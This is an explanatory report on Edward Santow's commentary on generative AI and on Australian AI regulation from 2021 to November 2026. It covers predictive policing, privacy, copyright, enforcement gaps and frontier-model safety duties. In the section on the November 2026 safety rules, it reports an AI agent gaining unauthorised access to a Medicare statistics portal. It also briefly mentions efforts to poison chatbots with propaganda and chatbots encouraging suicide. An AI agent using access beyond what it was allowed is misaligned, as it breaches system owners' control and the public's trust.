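# Edward Santow on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2023

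## Who is Edward Santow, and what debate was he joining?

Edward Santow is an Australian human rights lawyer who works on the law and governance of artificial intelligence. He was Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021 and now co-directs the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) with Nicholas Davis and Sally Cripps. Since 2023 he has written and spoken about generative AI, the kind of software that ChatGPT made famous, mostly for people in Australian government, business and the legal profession. Some of the positions he takes today appear in a report he led as Commissioner, before ChatGPT was released.

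### From discrimination cases to the 2021 report

Before he became Commissioner, Santow ran the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a Sydney legal organisation that takes on test cases and policy work. He first became interested in AI because of a police list, well before any chatbot. In a 2021 interview with Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, he said that many of his cases had involved disability discrimination, and he applied their lesson to technology. A website that does not work with a screen reader keeps a blind person out much as a building without a ramp keeps out a wheelchair user, which matters a good deal if the website is for government services.

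Santow had a broad role as Commissioner. SXSW Sydney's festival biography, *Edward Santow*, lists refugees and migration, LGBTI rights, national security and an international convention against torture alongside AI and new technology. The technology work took three years and ended with a report containing 38 recommendations, which reached federal Parliament in 2021.

The report's main recommendation was to create an independent AI safety commissioner. Santow told Cosmos that the new office would help regulators keep up with a fast-moving technology and provide trusted expertise, especially to a government that was itself adopting AI. The report also recommended a moratorium on facial recognition and other biometric technology in decision-making until Parliament had legislated for it, and funding for the Human Rights Commission to write guidelines on how anti-discrimination law applies to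 decisions made with AI.

Santow's usual example from that period was a bank that trains a system on decades of its own lending decisions. In the earlier decades, prejudice made women much less likely to get loans. The system finds this pattern, treats it as information about who repays, and scores women lower, even if nobody at the bank intends it. The best-known Australian case of automation going wrong was Robodebt, the government's automated welfare debt scheme, which made unlawful demands and later led to a Royal Commission.

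Santow said the project began with the hypothesis that Australia would need "a whole heap of new legislation", but it finished with a shorter list because much of the existing law wasn't being enforced.

The AI systems in the 2021 report recognise, score or sort people. A bank, a police force or a welfare agency buys such a system and uses it on people who may never learn that it exists. Hardly anyone outside those organisations had ever used one.

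### What ChatGPT changed

Generative AI, by contrast, learns patterns from data and then produces original content, according to Madden's (2024) explanation for Australian lawyers. For text, the main component is a large language model. In training, the model processes an enormous amount of writing and is adjusted until it is good at predicting what comes next. To answer a question, it predicts a fragment of text, adds it to the existing text, and repeats the process. The same model can therefore translate, summarise, draft a letter or write computer code. Related systems produce images and sound.

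The technique already existed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and let anyone use it through a chat window. Fidler (2023), in *ChatGPT*, a note for law librarians, records more than a million users in the first week and a $10 billion deal with Microsoft to build the software into Bing and other products. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, recalled that when he took office in March 2022 he had no inkling that generative AI would occupy him (Bell, 2025). By October 2025 he was reading, thinking and worrying about it "almost every single day". He dated the change to ChatGPT's release and did not think it hyperbole to say that the world had changed.

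ChatGPT does seem to have changed the debate about AI, whatever its effect on the world. Ministers and company directors who had never seen a credit-scoring algorithm could try ChatGPT themselves. There were also new complaints, because companies had trained these models on text and pictures from the web, generally without asking the people who made them, and lawsuits followed. In October 2023 Santow joined a panel on this subject at the SXSW Sydney festival, which compared the training of generative models with the disputes over sampling in hip hop in the 1980s and 1990s. As a lawyer, he had mainly been concerned with what institutions do to people with AI, but he was now part of a much larger debate in which nearly everyone was a user.

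### Australian AI policy, 2023 to mid-2026

The Australian government responded with a review in 2023, when Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, began consulting on how the law should change for AI. *The end of the digital wild west*, a UTS article Santow co-wrote that August, called the review a once-in-a-generation exercise and quoted Husic telling the national broadcaster, "I think the era of self-regulation is over." It also reported his caveats that regulation would concentrate on "high-risk elements" and that the government wanted to get "the balance right".

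Early in 2024 the government published an interim response to the consultation, and Husic appointed Santow to a temporary AI Expert Group to advise his department on the next step. In UTS's *Ed Santow appointed to AI Expert Group*, Santow said that the basic rights and dignity of the community should be the primary focus in designing, using and regulating AI. He also urged the government to listen to civil society, business and the public as well as to the group. When he comments on the proposal that came next, he is partly commenting on a process he had advised.

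That proposal appeared in September 2024, as a paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Kosterit (2026), in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, summarises it. There were ten guardrails, concerned with the testing, transparency and accountability of high-risk systems, and they would have bound both developers and deployers, that is, the organisations that put a system to use. The paper left the legal form open and offered three options:

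- amend existing laws, one field at a time;
- pass framework legislation, an economy-wide statute that sets default definitions and rules, with changes to other laws to match;
- pass a new Act specific to AI.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to respond, until 4 October 2024. It also issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which businesses could follow in the meantime.

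No bill followed. Tim Ayres replaced Husic in a cabinet reshuffle in May 2025, and on 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, which dropped the guardrails. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, writes that the proposal "evaporated" with the change of minister. Kosterit puts more weight on the consultation, which drew over 300 responses, including industry warnings that the guardrails would hold back productivity and innovation. The explanations are compatible, and the government said only that it would not proceed "at this time". The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, welcomed the decision.

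The Plan aims to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. For safety, it relies on voluntary guidance and technology-neutral law (law that forbids or requires conduct whatever tool is used). Fraser objects that the government's own consultation had found existing law inadequate to the risks of AI, and that the Plan never acknowledges the contradiction. A Treasury report of October 2025 did support the government's new view, finding consumer law basically fit to deal with AI, but it covered only that field of law, and the guardrails were meant for the whole economy.

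The Plan's one new safety body is the AI Safety Institute. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, it monitors and tests emerging AI capabilities, shares what it learns, and gives existing regulators independent advice. This comes fairly close to providing the expertise the Human Rights Commission asked for in 2021, but it is doubtful that it has the independence the Commission also wanted. Fraser argues that the institute needs more independence, a clearer remit and stronger powers, and thinks its budget of A$29.9 million over four years is far too small for the work expected of it.

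In February 2026 the government also abandoned a planned permanent advisory body, which was to replace the temporary group Santow had sat on. It had spent 15 months and A$200,000 on convening the body.

Policy changed again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI within his own department, with immediate effect, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. The Office is to coordinate a single set of national AI standards. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the standards would impose energy and water requirements on large data centres and strengthen the rights of artists and other creators, and the government expected to bring legislation to Parliament in early 2027. Albanese also continued to rule out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would let companies train models on Australian works without permission.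 In Science Media Centre's *Albanese announces Office of AI*, Vitomir Kovanović, an academic at Adelaide University, called the Office a positive step but "about three years late".

Five days later a group of ministers published a list of five AI safety priorities:

- a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies build in safety from the start;
- a second round of privacy reform;
- AI safety in the workplace;
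- a look at consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, where a retailer uses what it knows about shoppers to set prices;
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

Fraser points out that most of these were old promises. The Robodebt Royal Commission, for example, had recommended the last of them in July 2023. At least one has since progressed. In October 2026 the Communications Minister, Anika Wells, introduced a digital duty of care bill to amend the Online Safety Act, according to a list of articles by ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making. Parliament had also set up a joint committee on AI in August, with a report due on 30 November 2026.

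### The safety rules announced in November 2026

The July speech contained little about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, but the proposed standards covered it by September. The journalist cmwlsn (2026), in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, was "pleasantly surprised" to find safety arrangements for such models in the consultation. The matter became urgent that month, when OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that the notice went to a generic public inbox. Ministers thought the damage minor but the three-month delay unacceptable, and they commissioned a rapid review.

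On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced six duties for AI companies. They would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and mitigate serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as the standards change.

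The duties would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The government defines these as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers is not one of them, and neither is an employer that screens job applicants with software. By contrast, the mandatory guardrails of 2024 covered high-risk uses and also applied to deployers. ADM+S lists a piece, published the day after the announcement, in which Fraser asks whether the government is focusing on the right risks, given the harms that everyday AI systems cause.

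None of this was law when Albanese announced it. Although So writes that the government "has established" a regulator, Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) more accurately reports that future legislation will create the regulator, which could then impose significant penalties. The government had set no date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes, so the July estimate of early 2027 is the best guide available.

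The government accepted all 18 recommendations of the Medicare review, but according to Xinhua, one of them was only to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes another option, which is to make it an offence not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model. Santow expected civil penalties to be more useful.

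### Santow's statements since 2023

Attributing statements to Santow takes some care because he often writes with others, HTI makes submissions as an institute, and his fellow directors give their own talks. For example, UTS's *How AI working together with human intelligence can enhance scientific discovery* (2023) describes a talk on AI and scientific discovery that Sally Cripps, a fellow director, gave to a Royal Society of New South Wales forum in November 2023. She was not speaking for him. The table sets some of his main dated statements beside the policy history above.

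| Date | Form | Audience | Subject | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2023 | Article, UTS | General readers | The return of law to technology policy; Husic's review | Co-written |
| 17 October 2023 | Panel, SXSW Sydney | Festival audience | Generative AI, creators' rights and the history of music sampling | Shared panel; the published summary is the festival's |
| Early 2024 | Statement on joining the AI Expert Group, UTS | Government and the public | Human rights as the basis of AI reform; wide consultation | His alone |
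| 11 November 2026 | Press comment, Dynamic Business | Business readers | Civil and criminal penalties for AI companies | His alone |

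## Which risks of generative AI does he call old, and which new?

Santow treats most of the harms he expects from AI as older than ChatGPT. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) draw the distinction most clearly in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*. They say AI can amplify existing risks, such as cyberattacks, or trigger them in new settings, as with widespread discrimination in hiring. They say it may sometimes create entirely new risks too, and their one example is workers losing their skills because they rely too much on large language models.

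That scheme comes from HTI. In interviews, Santow discusses the risks one at a time without sorting them, so calling any of them old or new is mostly an inference from whether he explains it by referring to generative AI or to an earlier system.

### The police list

The earlier system Santow returns to most often is a police list he came across at the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, which ran a free legal service for young people who had had bad encounters with the police. In a Queensland Law Society interview, published in QLS Proctor as *Still on a learning curve*, he recalled that all of these clients had dark skin. Some were as young as 12, and most had not even been accused of a serious offence. The police eventually disclosed that they kept a list, the Suspect Targeting Management Plan. As Santow remembers it, a minister then admitted in the New South Wales Parliament that an "algorithm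 or AI-based system" was picking out young people who might go on to a life of crime. The theory was that repeated police checks would set them on the right path.

Santow thought this could not work, since harassment does not make anyone trust the police. He saw a bigger problem in how people were selected. In LexisNexis' *Q&A with Authors Edward Santow and Daniel Nellor*, he said the algorithm was misfiring and made Aboriginal young people far more likely to end up on the list. It was the first time he could say that AI might violate human rights "at scale". He made the same point on a podcast written up by Mukherjee, and stressed that the police had meant the system to be more data-driven.

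The state's police watchdog largely confirms the harm but attributes less of it to the algorithm. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission's *Operation Tepito Interim Report*, from January 2020, covers the version in force when Santow came across the list. The Commission called it a predictive policing strategy and noted that police were supposed to carry out a standardised risk assessment. But local commands had wide discretion over whom to target, and the Commission thought they chose in an "unstructured and ad hoc manner". The 429 young people it examined included a nine-year-old with no history of charges. Police had recorded 72% of the group as possibly Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The police, who count differently, put the share at 42% in one place and 47% in another.

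A score came later, with the version introduced in November 2020. Law Enforcement Conduct Commission's *Operation Tepito Final Report* (2023) explains how it worked:

- Software gave each offence points for seriousness, by subtracting its place in a national ranking from 185. Murder ranks first, so it scored 184.
- A person's total came from recent charges and, with less weight, from other police reports.
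- The software then showed officers a shortlist of people who scored over 400.

Officers could ignore the shortlist and often did. Of the 128 young people with a recorded score, 38 scored below 400 and five scored zero. When the police surveyed their intelligence officers in March 2023, none relied on the score alone.

The score did have the kind of flaw Santow describes. A charge counted in full even if a court later dismissed it, and a single incident could count several times, once as a police report and again for each charge. A group that the police stop and charge more often will score higher, whatever its members have done. Police identified 48% of the 133 young people in this second review as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, while Aboriginal people make up about 4.5% of the state's 12-to-25-year-olds. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission concluded that the selection process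 could only "repeat and compound" the existing imbalance in the justice system.

"Misfiring" is probably the wrong word, because it suggests a fault in the software. The trouble seems to have come mainly from police records and officers' judgement, with software playing a smaller part. But Englezos (2023), like Santow, treats the list as algorithmic in the law journal article *Policing by algorithm*. The police stopped using it on young people in October 2023, after a six-year campaign described in PIAC's *Ending the STMP SIPSI case study* (2024). The Commission believed the practice met the legal threshold for maladministration, but made no formal finding because it had ended.

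### Old problems in new forms

*Machines in Our Image*, the 2024 book Santow wrote with Daniel Nellor, argues that AI can bring back old problems such as discrimination in new forms. The two told LexisNexis that AI "tethers us to the past" because it uses past data to predict the future. They propose building and governing AI around human rights and the ideas of dignity, equality and respect behind them.

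The argument fits the bank in Santow's lending example and also a chatbot, which learns from what people have already written. It is less clear that AI is the reason an institution stays tied to its past, because police officers who chose names from local knowledge produced a similarly lopsided list with or without a score.

Privacy is another older concern. Santow told QLS Proctor that during a large public consultation a few years earlier, people kept saying they had just realised that their personal information could be used against them. He called personal information the fuel of AI, because these systems become useful by learning from people. Davis and colleagues mention an Australian company that turned laptops into covert recorders to monitor staff working from home.

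They also describe decisions that nobody explains. Airbnb used an AI system to judge from public data whether customers were trustworthy. Some Australians were banned without being given a reason, and sex workers appear to have been singled out. The consumer group CHOICE reported this in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Government decisions worry Santow more, especially after Robodebt, and he was still writing about them in June 2026. Santow and Sacher (2026) found it "baffling" that a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support, would allow automated decisions with so few safeguards.

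### Fluent, usually right, suddenly wrong

Santow's concerns about generative AI in particular start with accuracy. He told QLS Proctor that these systems are "optimised to be fluent rather than accurate". They write as well as an educated person, and readers tend to take good writing as a sign of knowledge. People learn to distrust a source that is constantly wrong, but he worried that a chatbot may be right many times in a row and then wildly wrong, by which time its user has stopped checking.

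The person who asked the question is usually the first to be misled by this sort of error, whereas the errors on the police list harmed people whom an institution was judging.

In The Callover's *Artificial Intelligence and the law, with Edward Santow* (2025), an interview dated 22 January 2025, a long time ago in this field, Santow said that companies were trying to fix inaccuracy by feeding their models more and more training data. He pointed out that more data brings in lies as well as truth, so the method might hit a limit. This picture was incomplete even then. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, and some chatbots could already search the web. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward the correct ones, so they do optimise for accuracy as well as fluency. Models have become far more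 capable since the interview, and no limit of the kind he suspected has stopped them.

However, fabrication is still a problem for the courts. *Chief Justice warns of AI fabrication, delegation in international arbitration* (Neilson, 2025) reports Andrew Bell's warning to arbitrators in November 2025. In March 2026, *Wired for Justice* (Law Institute of Victoria, 2026), an interview with Victoria's Chief Justice, still listed hallucinated citations among the risks. In July, Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University told the Science Media Centre that submissions in Australian cases had contained fictitious cases and quotations.

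These warnings and examples don't include an error rate. Invented cases could keep turning up in court even as models improve, because many more people use the models. Santow's point about false security may apply even more to better models. A lawyer who finds a mistake in every tenth answer will keep checking, but will probably stop once mistakes appear only in every thousandth.

Hussain also worries about the one risk that HTI calls entirely new. Students who hand their reasoning to AI can produce impressive work and feel capable, yet be unable to explain the work or repeat it without help. Whether this risk is new is debatable, since people had similar worries about calculators and autopilots, but a language model can take over reasoning and writing in almost any subject.

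### Copyright in the training data

Santow's other complaint specific to generative AI is about how companies built it. He told QLS Proctor that they scraped the open web, certainly including copyright material. He called it an "open question" whether the resulting applications are lawful.

Australian policy has developed since then, but it has not resolved the issue Santow raised. In July 2026, Albanese ruled out a copyright waiver for AI companies, leaving the existing law in place. That decision protects creators from a new exception but doesn't settle whether companies have already broken the law, and much of the training took place overseas, where Australian law may not apply. Niloufer Selvadurai, a professor of technology law at Macquarie University, told the Science Media Centre that several major lawsuits around the world were still undecided and that Australia could not effectively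 resolve the matter alone.

The government's position also faces commercial pressure. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University said in the same collection of comments that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had indicated that any investment in Australian data centres would depend on an exemption for text and data mining. In its 2025 submission, HTI raised a general concern about weakening existing protections but took no position on copyright reform.

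### Scams, deepfakes and propaganda

Davis and colleagues try to estimate the cost of malicious AI use. They put Australian scam losses at A$2.7 billion in 2023 and a little over A$2 billion in 2024. They then cite a rise of more than 25% in the first four months of 2025, attributed to AI, and suggest the extra cost could be around A$500 million a year.

This figure is weak. It is about a quarter of the 2024 total, so it depends on AI having caused the whole increase and on four months being representative of a year. The only source for the link to AI is one trade-press article. Official figures cited in the same submission show that reported losses fell by almost 26% in 2024, when generative AI was already cheap and widely available. Even a full year at the higher 2025 rate would leave losses below those of 2023. AI very likely helps scammers write convincing messages and imitate voices,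 but these numbers don't show how large that effect is.

Their other examples are more concrete. Data from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, showed that explicit deepfakes of underage Australians had doubled since 2023. Journalists found chatbots that had encouraged young people to take their own lives. Before the 2025 federal election, a largely automated pro-Russian website spread propaganda on Australian topics, and the national broadcaster reported that the operation was also trying to "poison" AI chatbots. Santow discussed such threats to information and democracy on the Technology & Security podcast, in *Australia's AI future*.

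Under HTI's scheme, scams and propaganda are old risks that AI amplifies. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide is harder to classify, and HTI doesn't try to. Its list of "AI-related harms" is also rather loose. One entry is that 76% of Australians have experienced harm because of a data breach, though data breaches can happen without AI. Another is a June 2022 figure on manipulative website design.

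Santow does not appear to have said anything publicly about catastrophic risk or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

### The knife and its good uses

Santow compares AI to a knife. He told QLS Proctor that people have sliced bread with knives for millennia, but a knife can also be used to stab someone. The usual term for this is dual use (the printed transcript has "dual reference", presumably a mishearing). He accepts that the idea is not unique to AI, but thinks it matters more there because AI is so powerful.

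His favourite example of a good use of AI is Seeing AI, a Microsoft phone app for people who are blind or have low vision. It describes what is in front of the phone and can name people the user knows. This helps users manage tasks such as a trip to the supermarket, which he called "life changing". Microsoft released the app in 2017, so this benefit is also older than ChatGPT. The app also shows how the same technology can be both useful and risky, because it recognises faces, and Santow's 2021 report asked for a moratorium on facial recognition in decision-making.

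He was also excited that some regulators now use AI to look for signs that a lawyer is misusing clients' money. This resembles the police list in that software searches records for people who may be doing wrong, but lawyers are much better able to defend themselves than a 12-year-old.

The benefit he connects most directly with generative AI is legal information. He said most people with a legal question have no one to ask, because they can't afford a lawyer and legal aid and community legal centres can't help everyone who needs it. Free chatbots give them something they would not otherwise have. Doraisamy (2024), in *New book explores essential human considerations in age of AI*, quotes his broader claim that AI is helping to "democratise information and even insights".

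Santow added "an asterisk" for hallucinations, which is an important qualification. He told the same interviewer that experienced lawyers are better at noticing when an answer about the law is wrong. Someone who uses a chatbot because they have no lawyer is less likely to notice a mistake, and may act on the answer without anyone else seeing it.

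## Does he think existing law is enough?

Santow thinks Parliament needs to update Australian law for AI, but also that the law already forbids much of the harm people do with AI and that regulators and courts often fail to apply it. He argued this in August 2023 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, with Nicholas Davis and Sophie Farthing, the head of HTI's Policy Lab. The University of Technology Sydney republished the article as *Do we need a new law for AI?*, with a summary calling regulation crucial "but first we could try enforcing the laws we already have". That "first" is misleading, because Santow and his co-authors also call reform urgent and never suggest it should wait for better enforcement.

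### The abacus and the enforcement gap

The article begins by noting that technology companies, which had long treated the law as a brake on innovation, now ask for regulation. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Congress that regulation of AI was "essential". The article accepts that such requests may be partly sincere, since executives can see that the dangers of AI might overshadow its benefits. To show why regulation matters, it cites OceanGate, which avoided safety certification in the name of rapid innovation. Its submersible disintegrated on a dive to the Titanic, killing everyone on board.

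But they also notice that when companies ask governments to make laws for AI, they imply that no current law applies to it. The authors call this "plain wrong".

This is a little unfair to Altman, since a company can ask for new safety rules while accepting that the law of negligence already binds it. In HTI's 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission, Davis and colleagues cite the same testimony as evidence that companies need regulation to keep them on track. The premise that no law covers AI is still worth attacking, because a business that believes it won't check what it already owes its customers.

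The authors give the counterexample of a person who advises customers on health insurance. Taking secret commissions or giving negligent advice is equally unlawful whether the adviser uses an abacus or the most sophisticated AI.

Santow, Davis and Farthing attribute a significant part of the problem to inconsistent enforcement, and they tell regulators, courts, lawyers and community organisations to "up their game". They don't explain why enforcement fails, but their example suggests a reason. A customer who gets bad advice from a person can ask how the adviser reached it. If software picked the policy, the customer may never find out, the adviser may be unable to explain the choice, and the software company may be overseas. The adviser owes the same duty in both cases, but the customer will find it much harder to prove a breach when software made the choice. So more effort from regulators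 probably won't be enough without new law, for example on who has to keep records and who has to prove what.

### What the 2023 article asked for

To remedy weak enforcement, Santow and his co-authors proposed an AI Commissioner, an idea from the Human Rights Commission's 2021 report. The Commissioner would be an independent expert who advises government and business and tells regulators how existing law applies to AI. The proposal doesn't mention any power to fine or sue.

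They wanted law reform to start with privacy, because AI relies on personal information. The Attorney-General's Department had already published a review of the Privacy Act. The government had not yet committed to acting on it, but did so the following month, when it accepted most of the proposals.

Santow and his co-authors thought reform was particularly urgent for facial recognition. The consumer group CHOICE had found companies using it in shopping centres, sports stadiums and workplaces without proper protection against unfairness or mass surveillance. In 2021 Santow had asked for a moratorium on some uses until Parliament legislated. By 2023 he and his co-authors were asking for that legislation, and wrote that clear reforms could make safe use possible.

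Lastly, they insisted that Australian law protect people "at least as effectively" as Europeans are protected. The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, a long statute with detailed rules for high-risk systems, which they did not want Australia to copy mindlessly. Their standard is demanding, and they don't say how anyone would measure it.

Davis and colleagues later gave a good example of a gap in existing law. Meta, the owner of Facebook, confirmed to the Australian Parliament that its European users could stop it from training generative AI on their personal data. Australians did not have this choice because no Australian law required Meta to offer it, so even perfect enforcement of existing law would not have helped them.

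### The "third way"

HTI developed the position in September 2025, in the submission Santow wrote with Davis and Sarah Sacher. A month earlier, the Productivity Commission published an interim report on data and digital technology. According to Davis and colleagues, the Commission wanted to pause the mandatory guardrails until the government had looked for gaps in existing law, and warned that poorly designed regulation could stifle investment without improving outcomes. It preferred rules that were proportionate, based on risk and outcomes, and technology-neutral where possible. HTI agreed with those aims but thought they led to a different policy.

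The submission places HTI's "third way" between two alternatives. One is a deliberately permissive approach, which relies mainly on existing law and waits to see what harm occurs, and which HTI associates with the US federal government under President Trump. The other is detailed legislation like the EU's. Almost any proposal would look moderate between those two, but this one is fairly specific. It has five parts:

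- a quick analysis of the gaps in existing law, limited to the areas where AI poses the greatest risk;
- technology-neutral reform by default, with AI-specific rules only where neutral ones are unlikely to work;
- early action on reforms that have already been through careful review, chiefly privacy reform and a framework for automated decisions by government;
- framework legislation for high-risk AI across the economy;
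- support for regulators, so that they have the skills, money and powers to oversee AI.

HTI wants the gap analysis to be quick because it thinks the main priorities are already clear: consumer and competition law, discrimination, online safety, intellectual property and employment. It thinks searching all Australian law for deficiencies would be "Herculean" and unnecessary, and that the delay would be risky. A government that waits may legislate in a hurry after an emergency, as HTI thinks Australia has done on cybersecurity and social media.

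### How framework legislation would work

If Parliament only amends existing laws one at a time, Davis and colleagues expect inconsistent definitions and overlapping duties. A retailer might have to assess the same system under privacy, consumer and employment law, each with its own idea of risk. A framework Act would set the definitions and rules once, as defaults, and other Acts could depart from them where there was good reason. It would contain:

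- a clear regulatory objective;
- a definition of risk, with a process for assessing it;
- a duty on developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to reduce risks;
- a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI is legally liable for its impact, unless they can rebut it;
- enforcement, including oversight by the relevant regulators.

Under the Act, organisations would judge risk partly from context rather than rely on a complete list of high-risk uses. For example, HTI contrasts use in law enforcement with use in a computer game. Organisations would also consider benefits, dangers and safeguards such as human oversight, and apply a proportionality test when rights and interests conflict.

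Suppose the Australian Federal Police wanted to compare faces in security footage with a database of wanted people. This would be high-risk because a wrong match could lead to an arrest. The police might find a dangerous suspect sooner, but they would also scan crowds of people suspected of nothing, and the software might make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. A proportionality test might allow a search for a murder suspect but not for someone with unpaid fines.

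Reasonable steps for the developer would probably include testing the software on a population like Australia's. The police might need to have a trained officer check every match and to keep a record of the result. If they still detained the wrong person, that person would not have to find out whether the fault lay in the software, the database or the officer's judgement, because the police would be liable unless they could rebut the presumption. Parliament could also replace the default with a stricter law for policing, perhaps one that required a warrant.

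The presumption is probably the best argument for a framework Act, because it deals with the problem of proof that makes the insurance adviser hard to sue, and does so in every field at once. However, the submission doesn't specify what evidence would rebut the presumption, which would have little effect if courts accepted "we followed the vendor's instructions" as a rebuttal.

The promise of clarity is less convincing because a business still has to read the other Acts if any of them can depart from the defaults.

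HTI's economic evidence doesn't settle the matter either. With the e61 Institute, an Australian economic research body, HTI compared the three approaches and concluded that pragmatic, technology-neutral reform was best for productivity. Davis and colleagues call this "akin" to their third way. But in the approach they describe, policymakers rely first on current law and depart from it only where there is a case for doing so. The government could describe its own policy in much the same way. So the comparison supports technology neutrality more than a framework Act, and HTI was assessing its own preferred option.

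None of the submission's seven recommendations mentions the AI Commissioner proposed in 2023. HTI concentrates instead on strengthening the regulators Australia already has.

### Why the government disagreed

The government agrees with Santow that current law applies to AI, and it accepts that the law will need some changes. In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promises to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed". Santow and the government disagree about whether Australia also needs economy-wide rules for high-risk AI, and about how long to wait for evidence of harm before making them.

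In his 2026 *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, gave the government's reasons for having neither a central AI authority nor a single AI Act. The authority would overlap with every existing regulator, so it would either duplicate their work or encourage them to leave AI to someone else. The Act could be out of date as soon as Parliament passed it. Charlton preferred to make every agency responsible for AI in its own field, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute.

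The worry about duplication is reasonable if the new body has its own powers, but it hardly applies to the 2023 AI Commissioner, whose job was to support other regulators.

His worry about speed applies better to a European-style statute than to HTI's proposal. HTI wants general duties because, it argues, detailed rules are hard to keep up to date with technology. A duty to take reasonable steps can last a very long time. The law of negligence, on which the abacus example depends, is much older than the computer. The main drawback of general duties is that they are vague, and a small business can learn very little from the phrase "reasonable steps" until a regulator explains it. Davis and colleagues more or less concede this when they say a technology-neutral approach depends on consistent interpretation, proactive guidance and properly resourced regulators.

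The Productivity Commission was cautious for a different reason. It thought Australia should be a "regulation taker", since foreign rules would shape how AI companies behave in Australia anyway. HTI replied that Australia can no longer rely on this, because US and European rules have diverged and companies now offer weaker protection where the law allows it. Meta's treatment of its Australian users supports HTI's argument. Foreign rules also don't apply to the many Australian companies that do no business abroad.

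### Gaps that enforcement cannot fill

Fraser, the Queensland legal academic, is more critical of relying on existing law, which the government's own consultation had found inadequate. He stresses that the abandoned guardrails would have required basic fairness, accountability and transparency, and that they came out of two and a half years of consultation and expert advice.

Laws against deception and negligence don't necessarily provide these things. An honest, careful lender may still not give a rejected applicant a useful explanation of how its software reached the decision. Santow's abacus example shows that using AI is no excuse for breaking the law, but the law could still fail to cover everything it should.

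Fraser also complains that the government's separate initiatives don't fit together and that it isn't clear who is meant to coordinate them. He thinks the digital duty of care might help, because it could be general and flexible enough to cover many kinds of harm. HTI reasons similarly about framework legislation, although a duty on digital services would not obviously cover a police force or a welfare agency.

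### Santow's response to the National AI Plan

Santow was milder when the Plan appeared in December 2025. In a statement from the Human Technology Institute, he noted that the Plan recognised the need to improve consumer, privacy, copyright and workplace law. He said Australia's failure to modernise its laws was causing "real harm in the community", citing AI-enabled scams, deepfakes and abuse. He also returned to enforcement, saying that legal protections are "only as good as our ways of applying and enforcing them" and that the government now needed to say how it would support regulators. In the same statement, Davis praised the Plan for putting workers and communities at its centre.

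Santow's quoted remarks don't mention the guardrails that the Plan had just dropped, or the framework legislation he had recommended less than three months earlier. He seems unlikely to have changed his mind so quickly. He may have thought it more useful to hold ministers to their remaining promises than to protest about one they had abandoned. Charlton ended his keynote by quoting HTI's line that success would depend on how quickly the government fulfilled its commitments, and agreed with it.

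### How far the government has met his requests

The government has gone furthest on privacy. Adam Ford of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarises the changes in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* (2026). Parliament passed a first set in late 2024. It gave the privacy regulator new enforcement powers, required some transparency about automated decisions and let people sue over serious invasions of privacy.

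The draft bill for the second set came out on 31 August 2026. Its most important proposal is a "fair and reasonable" test, which would stop organisations from relying on consent and a long privacy notice. Ford explains that an organisation would have to show that its handling of personal information was objectively fair, given the information's sensitivity, people's expectations, the potential harm and whether the use was proportionate to its purpose. People could also ask large digital platforms to destroy their personal information, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026).

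HTI had defended both measures in 2025, when the Productivity Commission opposed the right to erasure and suggested a different way for companies to comply with privacy law. The government has followed HTI's advice on these points, but slowly. Three years after Santow and his co-authors called privacy the starting point, the Attorney-General's Department still described the bill on its *Privacy Reform* consultation page as subject to further consideration.

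The announcement of the bill includes no specific rule on facial recognition, although the new test could restrict it. For example, a sign at the gate might no longer be enough for a stadium that scans every visitor's face to catch a few banned fans, since the stadium would have to show that scanning everyone was proportionate. It might well argue that it was, and a regulator or court would then have to decide. A dedicated law could settle the question in advance. Technology-neutral rules rely more on enforcement, which Santow thinks is weak in Australia.

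There has been less progress on automated government decisions. HTI said in 2025 that the government could act on this immediately, but in their July 2026 joint statement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, ministers promised only to develop a framework.

The safety rules announced in November 2026 go beyond the 2023 article in that the new regulator could impose significant penalties, whereas the AI Commissioner would have given advice. Lexie White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (2026) that the regulator would also work with the AI Safety Institute on technical oversight. Independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports should give the government information it currently lacks.

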